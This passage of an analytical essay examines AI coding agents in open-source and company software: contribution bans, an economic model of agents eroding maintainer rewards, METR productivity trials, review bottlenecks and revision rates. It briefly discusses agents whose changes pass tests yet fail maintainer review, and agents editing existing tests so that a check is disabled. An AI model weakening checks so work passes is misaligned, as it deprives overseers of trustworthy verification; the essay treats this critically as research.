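Some projects have loosened their rules on AI-written code, while others have tightened them or considered doing so. NetBox, which documents computer networks, dropped its ban and added instructions for AI agents. The search engine Meilisearch required disclosure when Hora and colleagues examined its policy, but by 11 November Open Source Says No, a catalogue of bans, quoted a new rule that rejects all AI-generated content from outsiders. In the mapping project QGIS, nyalldawson proposed a complete ban in autumn 2026 in *No ai contributions permitted*. Members of Codeberg,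 the nonprofit site that hosts Zig, voted in July to stop hosting entire projects if their software is "mostly" AI-generated, according to Sneddon (2026) in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*.

### "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

AI could also harm open source without anyone submitting a bad patch. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of what happens when people use libraries through AI agents. They call this vibe coding whether or not anybody reads the code. The argument runs as follows:

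1. A developer builds a program without knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep.
2. Each person who uses the program directly brings the developer some reward, such as reputation, job offers, or sales of support and paid extras.
3. A person who uses it through an agent gets the benefit without reading the documentation or reporting bugs, and so brings no reward.
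4. As more people use agents, the average reward per user falls, and fewer programs earn enough to cover the cost of sharing.
5. Developers build new software from existing libraries, so a smaller choice of libraries makes new programs more expensive to write, and even fewer appear.

If a fraction *v* of users work through agents, the average reward falls to 1 − *v* times its old level. In the model, the number of shared libraries is proportional to the reward divided by the cost of sharing, so it falls by the same proportion.

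Agents also make libraries easier to use and new software cheaper to write, but in an example from Koren and colleagues where 70% of users work through agents, the harm outweighs these benefits. Development costs fall by about 12%, enough to offset an 11% fall in the reward, but the reward falls by 70%. With the paper's preferred values, its formulas give 70% fewer shared libraries, with average quality about 5% lower. Users end up about 36% worse off, even after counting the convenience of agents.

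Some evidence fits the third step. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a tool for styling web pages, reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people than ever were using it. Revenue was down by nearly 80%. This is a serious warning, but it comes from one project and doesn't show how much of the fall in revenue was due to fewer people reading the documentation. Koren and colleagues also cite research that found ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

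The gloomy result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that maintainers earn rewards only from direct users. Developers would start as many projects as before if at least 84% of the reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the library, such as grants or company contracts, or if each agent user brought in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pay maintainers according to how often agents use their libraries, much as music services pay artists.

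The model instead predicts more new projects, better libraries and happier users if only professional developers use agents while the people they build for still deal with projects directly. It also assumes that people switch between direct use and agents more readily than between one library and another. If the reverse were true, it would predict that users end up better off despite having fewer libraries. Koren and colleagues based their values for how readily people make each switch on coding experiments and video game sales, because nobody had measured them for open source.

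The model also keeps the cost of sharing fixed, which may be its weakest point. If AI cut the cost of packaging, documentation and upkeep by 70% too, the formula would give the same number of shared libraries as before. Users in the model also can't ask an agent to write a missing library from scratch, an option that would make having fewer libraries to choose from less harmful.

A ban on AI contributions wouldn't solve the problem the model describes. Zig could reject every AI-written patch and still lose readers of its documentation to agents. The paper makes a much better case for paying maintainers differently than for a ban.

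### Contributors who hide their AI use

One objection to bans is that maintainers can't enforce them. AI-written code often shows no sign of how it was written, and Cro reports that some contributors who denied using an LLM had clearly used one. When nixCraft praised Gentoo's ban online, someone replied to ask what would happen if the project accepted undisclosed AI-written code, and suggested tighter reviews instead of a ban.

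Projects already depend on rules they can't fully enforce. A reader of the Linux news site LWN compares AI code to code copied without permission (lkundrak, 2024, in *Gentoo bans AI-created contributions*). A reviewer may not recognise either, so the project has to trust the contributor to follow the rules. Cro thinks critics who bring up detection have missed the point of Zig's policy, which is to help maintainers decide which contributors to invest in.

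His answer works fairly well when the goal is training newcomers. A ban discourages honest people from sending AI code, and it lets maintainers stop helping someone who is obviously pasting in an LLM's replies. It works less well for preventing copyright problems, because a single hidden contribution could contain copied code. Unlike a disclosure rule, a ban also leaves no record of which contributions to check if a court rules against a model.

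### Help that a ban turns away

A complete ban also deprives maintainers of help they could use. Claude found hundreds of bugs in the open-source libraries that Anthropic examined in 2026, but Zig's rules forbid using an LLM to look for bugs. Ghostty and Ladybird avoid this problem by letting their own maintainers use AI. When Ghostty announced one of its restrictions, it stressed that the project uses plenty of AI assistance and that many of its maintainers work with AI daily.

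Zig's ban may have lost it a contribution from Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun's developers keep their own version of Zig and made it compile Bun four times as fast, but they don't plan to offer the change to the main project because of the ban, according to Willison (2026). A Zig developer replied that the project would have refused the patch anyway because it affects the design of the language.

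## Small new programs, low-risk parts and large old codebases

Most of the striking examples of vibe coding are programs written from scratch. One of the most ambitious is VibeOS, an operating system that a university student, Kaan Şenol, built mainly by prompting Claude. It has its own kernel, a desktop with movable windows, a web browser, a music player and a version of Doom, and it runs on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer. It is a toy that nobody uses to store important data such as medical records, so if it crashes, its owner only has to restart it.

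Success like this carries over only partly to large old codebases. Agents do useful work in them and probably save even experienced developers some time, but they make mistakes there that they would have little chance to make in a new program. There is less evidence than the strong opinions on both sides suggest, and much of it is about outdated models.

### What an old codebase hides from an agent

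Şenol started with no existing code to break, whereas a change to an old system has to fit everything already there, including things that never enter the agent's context.

Suppose a travel company asks an agent to let customers change their phone numbers online. The company's programmers always mark old numbers as expired instead of overwriting them, because the fraud team sometimes needs them. Nobody has written this down, and the agent overwrites them. The codebase also has a function that puts phone numbers into a standard format, but it's called `fix_tel2`. The agent searches for "phone" and "format", doesn't find the function and writes its own version, which treats foreign numbers differently. A program in another repository reads the numbers every night and texts people whose flights have changed. It can't handle the new format, so some travellers don't get a text.

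All the tests pass. They check that the new number appears on the customer's page, and nobody ever wrote one for the text messages.

A small new program has few unwritten requirements, and the chance of meeting all of them falls quickly as their number grows. If an agent meets each one 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get a change that involves three of them right 86% of the time (0.95³) and a change that involves 20 right only 36% of the time.

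An agent that searched better would find `fix_tel2`, and a team can put its conventions in the agent's configuration file, but neither helps with a rule that only the fraud team knows. A newly hired programmer might also overwrite the number, but would probably ask a colleague about the odd column marked "expired", and would remember the answer.

Duplicate code seems to be getting more common. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication is up 81% and reuse of existing code down 70%, while refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) of legacy code has fallen 74% since 2023. Agents that write new functions instead of finding existing ones would produce this pattern, but so would hurried programmers, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

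### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on AI in mature software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had spent an average of five years on them and made about 1,500 commits each.

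Every developer listed tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Fixing the tasks first prevents a common distortion, in which AI appears to raise output because people split the same work into more pieces. Those allowed AI mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

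and got +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had made the developers slower. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the measured effect works out at about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developers' impression implies 1 hour 36 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

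The 19% figure is now out of date. The trial ran from February to June 2025, before the shift to agents, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues also warned that many of the likely causes were specific to this setting. Someone who has worked on a codebase for five years often knows which file to open, so AI helps them less than it helps a newcomer. Kenton Varda noticed much the same at Cloudflare.

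The gap between how fast the developers thought they were and their measured speed has held up better as a finding. It is a good reason not to judge speed by asking programmers how much faster they are.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use it, and the new developers took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group.

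METR prints these results as −18% and −4%, where a minus sign means faster work, and the signs are easy to misread. The research review *Vibe Coding* describes the returning group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", but it had changed from 19% slower to 18% faster.

The trial's bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but a person would need 20 hours to do.

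Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. A developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI cuts five of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 7.5 of her 20 hours, or 37.5%. If she holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks and shows a saving of 1.5 hours out of 12, or 12.5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Other developers had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

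For these reasons METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the size of the effect is unknown. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and gets about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It uses values chosen to favour a large speedup, so the 20% shows how much selection might have lowered the estimate and isn't a best guess.

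Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller, newer and less mature. If AI saved much more time in new code, the recruits should have saved more time than the returning developers, but they seem to have saved less. The intervals overlap far too much to conclude that AI works better in old code. Still, the trial doesn't support the common belief that the time savings disappear in old code.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a later pilot in which each participant had eight hours to speed up the same script for training an AI model, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, and a single script is very different from a million lines of old code. But Anthropic released the two models only months apart, so a measurement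 of AI's effect on speed can go out of date before publication.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. The travel company's change would have got full marks because no check covered the texts that failed to arrive.

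### Passing the tests and getting merged

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much automated tests miss when used to grade AI-written code (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that decide whether an AI has solved it. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have refused to merge roughly half of those that passed.

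That half is already adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treats a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose changes they approved 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their scores from the tests.

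Many of the rejected changes were just wordy or didn't follow the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. These projects are well tested and the problems were small, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. Tests probably miss even more in an old company system that has few of them. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because many were written to check one particular fix and will reject a different one that works. In its sample, METR found only one wrongly rejected solution among 27 problems.

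The study doesn't give the current failure rate, because the newest model it tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR also expects better instructions to fix many of the complaints about style. The agents did have one advantage, because METR asked the maintainers not to object to changes without new tests.

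### Agents on 20-year-old systems

DesignVerse, a company in Bucharest, has tested agents on much older software. *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the company's study of 15 private codebases from banking, aviation, defence and other industries. Each is 15 to 20 years old and has more than a million lines, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. About 20 engineers maintain each one.

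DesignVerse gave two popular agents tasks that called for a firm's own components. An agent failed a task if it invented a component or used a public one when the firm had its own. The two agents used the right internal code 55% to 59% of the time. When DesignVerse repeated a task, the agents gave the same answer only 61% to 69% of the time.

This is the same problem as in the `fix_tel2` example, but measured on real systems. In a bank, ignoring the internal component can cause much worse problems than untidy code, because that component may record every access for the auditors while the public library does not.

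DesignVerse sells a system that supplies agents with a company's code and documents, so it has an interest in the result. That system chose the right component 92% of the time and repeated its answers 97% of the time. But it also ran on DesignVerse's own model, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the added context. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the codebases are private and DesignVerse doesn't name the two agents.

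The low scores are for agents with full access to the code but no custom instructions, which is how most teams use them, DesignVerse's chief executive told Constantin. That may be too pessimistic for open source. Slightly more than half of the projects where Robbes and colleagues found agents at work had an agent configuration file or a setting to hide one. A team that has told its agent where the internal components are would presumably do better than 59%, but nobody has measured by how much.

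Some companies have deliberately given agents their worst code. LaunchDarkly sells a service that lets software companies turn features on for some users and not others. Harbaugh and Davis (2026), in *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase*, describe using AI to rewrite the company's oldest and most feared interface code, 66,000 lines accumulated over more than 12 years. They had six weeks, $10,000 to spend on AI, and orders not to disrupt customers.

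This is a company's account of its own project, and the code was about a seventeenth the size of the average codebase in METR's first trial. The account suggests that a codebase's age alone doesn't have to rule out using agents. But the project was a rewrite, so the old version could serve as a reference, as GCC did for Carlini's C compiler.

### Where a mistake costs little

Even a serious project has parts that matter much less than the rest, and AI encourages people to build more of them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR suspects that people spend some of the saved time on work they would once have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that is nice to have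 but matters little to the project. The figures are self-reported, the sample was far from random (about 2% of the people METR emailed replied), and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trials, gave the lowest estimates.

Linus Torvalds divided the work along these lines in AudioNoise, a hobby project for digital guitar effects that he published in January 2026. He wrote the audio code himself, in C. He explained in the README that he had more or less vibe coded the visualiser, a Python program that draws the sound as a picture. He knows little Python, and had begun by looking things up and copying what he found. He then had Google's agent Antigravity write the visualiser instead.

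This was a sensible place to vibe code. If the visualiser crashes, he sees it at once, and the guitar sound is unaffected. The main danger is a wrong but believable picture, which could lead him to look for a fault in audio code that works.

The usual list of safe places for AI-written code, which often includes internal tools, prototypes, documentation and tests, is only a rough guide. An internal tool can do harm if it renames customer accounts rather than photographs. A prototype is low-risk until somebody puts it into production. Most mistakes in documentation are minor, but a wrong command in the instructions for restoring a backup may destroy the backup when the company has already lost the original data.

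Maintainers seem more willing to accept agents' work when the job is narrow. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests to 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. Agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured jobs. Projects generally merged narrow, clearly defined changes more often than changes that required a wide understanding of the code, though the difference shrank in the latest quarter of each project's time with agents.

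The overall merge rate is less informative. Projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, but the rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex, which supplied almost two thirds of the pull requests. Without Codex, the rate is about 55%. Some of the difference may come from how people use the tools, since a Codex user can discard a bad draft before opening a pull request, which keeps it out of the count.

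Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people. The agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs, and on some measures were slightly less likely to. This is encouraging for agents working under review in established projects, but it doesn't show that they would do as well on the hardest jobs, which people mostly weren't giving them.

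### A test for low-risk parts

What code can reach and who relies on it are a better guide to its risk than its size or category. The worst it could plausibly do depends on everything it can read, change or send, and on everything people or other programs do with its output. A part is low-risk if three things are true of that worst case: the harm would be small, someone would soon notice it, and they could undo it.

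Torvalds's visualiser is low-risk. So is VibeOS, even though it is a whole operating system, as long as people only play with it. If someone types a bank password into its browser, the same code is no longer low-risk.

An internal dashboard that reads customer data fails the test, though less obviously, because the worst plausible outcome is a leak. Suppose a manager vibe codes one to show sales by region. It can't alter any records, and a blank chart would be obvious, but the agent might send every customer's name and address to the browser to draw a chart of totals, or create a web link that works without a password. Nobody would notice, because the page would look perfect, and the company couldn't get the data back once a stranger had copied it.

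The company can fix this without reading the dashboard's code by giving the dashboard access only to a separate table of daily totals that contains no names or addresses. Someone still has to read the code that produces the table, but it is only a few lines.

Whether the new version is good enough depends on how people use the numbers. Suppose the code that produces the totals counts an order twice if the customer has two addresses on file. If such customers place 8% of the orders, and their orders are of average size, reported sales will be 8% too high, and the chart will look normal. That hardly matters if the chart is only displayed on a screen in the corridor. If the company uses the chart to decide how much stock to order, somebody should first compare the totals with the accounts.

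If programmers merge changes to a payment service whenever its tests pass, having an agent write those tests is about as risky as having it write the service, even though customers never run the tests. Someone will investigate a test that rejects correct code. But a test that accepts faulty code passes just as a good test would on correct code, so the fault reaches users.

The team can find out how good the tests are by breaking the code on purpose, which is called mutation testing. For the payment service, they could delete the line that makes the server ignore a request it has already handled, then run the tests. If everything still passes, the tests would miss a bug that could charge customers twice. An agent can plant hundreds of such faults in an afternoon, but a person who knows payments should decide which ones the tests must catch.

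It also matters whether the agent adds tests or changes existing ones. New tests can raise false alarms, slow things down or make people overconfident, but they can't disable an existing check if the old tests stay unchanged and still run before every merge. An agent that edits the old tests can disable a check, so a reviewer should read every line of that change, however short.

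## Whether more code becomes more released software

So far, AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. One explanation is that people still have to review the code, which will continue to limit the gains. Another is that firms have not yet adapted their work to the tools.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases, the numbered versions of a program published for others to use. They used public activity and Microsoft's records of GitHub Copilot use to estimate when each developer started using an AI tool. They then compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers from the same year could have been using AI without leaving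 a trace.

The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the web version of Codex, work alone and return a pull request.

| | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
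| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The most often quoted figures are totals that add up effects measured on partly different developers, and the total for releases includes nothing for autonomous agents. Looking at interactive agents alone gives a cleaner comparison, and the gap is still large, with commits up 109% and releases up 20%.

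Developers often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of work, which can make any tool look effective. To measure this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run on any machine, and found that commits rose by 23%. Busy stretches could therefore explain some of the AI tools' effect on commits, but not most of it.

The figure for releases is less reliable. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, which for Claude Code means 2,800 of about 17,300, so it leaves out anyone who published a first program thanks to AI. Each release also counts once, however much it contains, so a project that publishes every month could double the number of new features in each version without affecting the count. Results also differed between tools, with releases rising by 29% among Claude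 Code users but hardly at all among users of Copilot's interactive agent or Codex.

### How one human step holds back the rest

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human work. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is near zero for buses and drivers, since a second bus is useless without a second driver, and very high for two brands of petrol. They estimate it at 0.25 for code and the human work that follows it, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work.

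Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its only reviewer can check 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20 changes and the elasticity is zero, the team finishes 12, a gain of 20%, and tripling the writing would add nothing more.

At 0.25 the limit is softer, because a reviewer with more changes to choose from can get somewhat more done. If the output of one step grows by a factor *A* and the human work at the next step stays the same, the model gives

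growth at the next step = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The 0.75 is a second estimate, and means that 1% more code would raise the next step's output by about 0.75%. Doubling the code would multiply that output by (0.75 × 2^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3), or about 1.43, which is a 43% gain. Ten times as much code would raise it by about 59%, and so would an unlimited amount.

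The model has five such steps between lines of code and releases, and each one reduces the gain. Applying the formula five times shows that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did all the later work as before. Releases rose by more than that among users of interactive agents, probably because the agents also helped with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. A tool that makes a late step slightly easier can therefore increase releases more than one that only writes code, however fast.

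The 0.25 is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues calculated it only from the autocomplete results, which date from 2022, and assumed that the elasticity was the same at every step. They also held human effort fixed, although a team with too much unreviewed code can move some programmers to reviewing.

### More apps, but no more use

Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000 a month.

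Demirer and colleagues found that total use of these new apps was flat or falling in all three stores. They measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The team also concludes that the new apps don't match people's particular needs any better. That seems too strong, because the number of apps also grew. If it doubled, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would have risen from 21 out of 100 to 28 out of 200. The stores also leave out programs that companies build for their own staff, and someone who vibe codes a shopping list for her family has no reason to publish it. The flat totals could mean that the new apps are poor, that people can't find them, or that people have no time for more apps.

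### Longer reviews at 718 firms

Public data from GitHub don't show how much finished work companies get from AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies this with records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program many teams use to track work.

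Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal approval takes longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted a tool with those that had not yet, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The effects of earlier assistants were between 5% and 12%, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. These figures are averages over whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, which helps explain why they are much lower than those for individual GitHub developers.

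To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the Jira tasks that teams closed once the code was in production, and the larger "epics" they closed when a whole feature was done. Neither count rose significantly. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%, though not a smaller one. There was also no sign that tasks had become bigger, based on a model trained to predict how long each would take. Employment didn't change significantly either, so the firms were not producing the same amount with fewer people.

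Reviewing took up much of the gain. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which reproduces a report from Ars Technica, states that the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49%. The share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Firms also had more of their workers reviewing.

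A longer wait does not by itself reduce output. If 20 pull requests arrive every day and each takes three days to approve instead of two, 20 are still approved every day after the initial delay. Output falls if the queue keeps growing, or if reviewing takes people away from other work. The rise in requested changes is better evidence of a bottleneck, because each extra round takes more of both the author's and the reviewer's time.

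Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and closed Jira tasks rose by 13.7%, though the Jira increase was only borderline statistically significant. Finished work may therefore be starting to grow, but the new version covers 655 firms instead of 718, so part of the difference from the earlier results could come from the change in the sample.

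Woodruff, a software writer, had argued days earlier that most teams would respond to the increase in code by approving changes without reading them. He withdrew the claim after the new paper reported that reviewers at the firms it studied were spending longer on each change and leaving more comments. Bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. He suspects, though, that companies paying for this kind of analysis are more disciplined than most.

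### The company that ordered a doubling

One company instead had people review a smaller share of its code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mostly used Cursor at first and later Claude Code, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study period.

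The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and attributed an increase of about 1.46 times to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time. It could be due to better models and AI review, or to something unrelated, so the true effect of AI probably lies between about 1.5 and 2.1 times. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers use the tools more.

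People ordered to double a number have a reason to inflate it, and pull requests are easy to inflate. In a small trial at Jellyfish, 18 of the company's own engineers more than doubled their pull requests after it turned on AI review, without writing more code. At the company with the mandate, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall. But agents tend to write longer code, and the records don't show how much the extra features were worth to customers.

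Developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. This is fairly direct evidence that AI saves less time in old code, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. METR's trials found no clear sign of such a difference.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It kept changes moving mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so people may also have been reading less closely.

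### What a revert rate can show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. This is somewhat reassuring, because the share would probably have jumped if much of the unread code had been breaking the product.

Reverts can fall as a share of pull requests even while their number grows. Suppose the company had 1,000 pull requests a month, 20 of them reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8, which would make 28 reverts out of 1,800. The share would drop from 2% to under 1.6%, but the team would have to undo eight more changes a month.

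Teams also tend to revert a change only if they notice the fault before other code depends on it. Otherwise they fix it. For example, a team that traced double charges to a payment function months later would add the missing check instead of removing the function. Undiscovered security holes and duplicate code don't cause reverts either. He and colleagues had no data on outages or customer complaints, and they present the flat rate only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

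### Cursor's short-lived boost

Messy code can slow a project down long before anyone reverts it. An earlier study led by the same researcher, Hao He, looked for this slowdown. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The study dated each adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file.

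In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months that gain had disappeared, but the decline in quality lasted. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 41%. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the program, rose by 30%. In a further analysis, the accumulated warnings and complexity appeared to be slowing the projects down.

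More code usually brings more warnings, so the 30% partly reflects the size of the first month's burst. Code growth is less likely to explain the rise in complexity, which remained after He and colleagues adjusted for how fast each project was growing. The speed gains could also have faded because some projects set up Cursor and soon stopped using it. Most of the projects were small, and half had three or fewer contributors.

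The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Its agent features arrived in November 2024 and became the default only in February 2025, so the study mostly covers early agents and the tools before them. The gain had not faded at the company with the mandate, which used newer tools. Developers there were producing about 1.3 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and 1.4 times as many after nine months. Paid engineers with a target to meet may also keep using a tool that volunteers would drop.

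### A lasting limit or a slow start

The best reason to expect review to remain a limit is that reviewers need to know the code. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data came from someone already familiar with the code. A firm can hire more reviewers in a month, but those reviewers need much longer to learn a large old system. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can clear a slow step as long as the step isn't "defined by technical or institutional knowledge", and reviewing a change to a bank's payment system requires a lot of both.

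According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now did. Her team faces this limit even though it has probably had as much access to good agents, and as much reason to reorganise around them, as any in the world.

But new technology has often taken years to pay off. He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also changed how people worked. Jellyfish adds that many companies have cautiously limited AI to maintenance and old bugs, which yields few new features. Most companies had also barely changed how they review code. About 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data used some AI review by March 2026, but it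 covered only 10.8% of pull requests.

The company with the mandate did reorganise, and it merged twice as many changes per developer, so review need not hold back merging. But it did this partly by having people read less code, and nobody outside the company knows how that affected outages or security. It is therefore still unclear whether a firm can release twice as much dependable software. Both explanations may also be right about different code, since an AI reviewer may be good enough for an internal chart long before it is good enough for payments.

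If slow reorganisation is the main problem, firms that rebuild their review process should finish features almost as fast as they write code, with no more outages or security incidents than before. If people's understanding is a lasting limit, finished work should barely increase at those firms too, or increase only where failures also do. A large company could test this most cleanly by giving all its teams the same agents, choosing at random which teams rely mainly on AI review, and counting finished features and failures for at least a year.

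Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if code review keeps its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. He worries that managers who see the larger figure will push for faster approvals. Teams could speed up approvals with better tests and smaller changes, but they could also do it by approving code that nobody has understood.

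## How much AI-written code is revised

In public projects, later commits change merged AI-written code about as often as human-written code. Researchers disagree about whether the changes to AI-written code are more often bug fixes. Much of the revision happens before the merge and takes up people's time, but counts of reverts don't include it.

### What developers report

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers had encountered AI answers that were "almost right", and 45% found debugging AI-written code time-consuming. These figures don't measure how often developers had either problem. They also predate the shift to agents in late 2025. Chat answers usually reach the programmer untested, whereas an agent can run the tests and fix some of its mistakes first. Still, the 2026 survey's answers about trust suggest that most developers expect to check AI output.

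Individual accounts vary widely. Cloudflare's OAuth library was repeatedly reworked in early 2025, while Boris Cherny said in January 2026 that he made no edits by hand. Models improved a lot between those dates, but Cherny's statement also covers only edits made by hand. Cloudflare's engineers rarely made those either, but they repeatedly asked the AI to revise its code. Developers who stop reading routine code, as Willison had by 2026, will also revise less of it, whether or not the code has improved.

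### Revision before the merge

Pull requests are a better record of revision than people's memories. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests, which developers opened in 157 open-source projects between late February and the end of April 2025, with 567 human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects.

| | Merged as first submitted | Merged after further commits | Not merged |
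|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code pull requests | 261 (46%) | 214 (38%) | 92 (16%) |
| Human pull requests | 302 (53%) | 214 (38%) | 51 (9%) |

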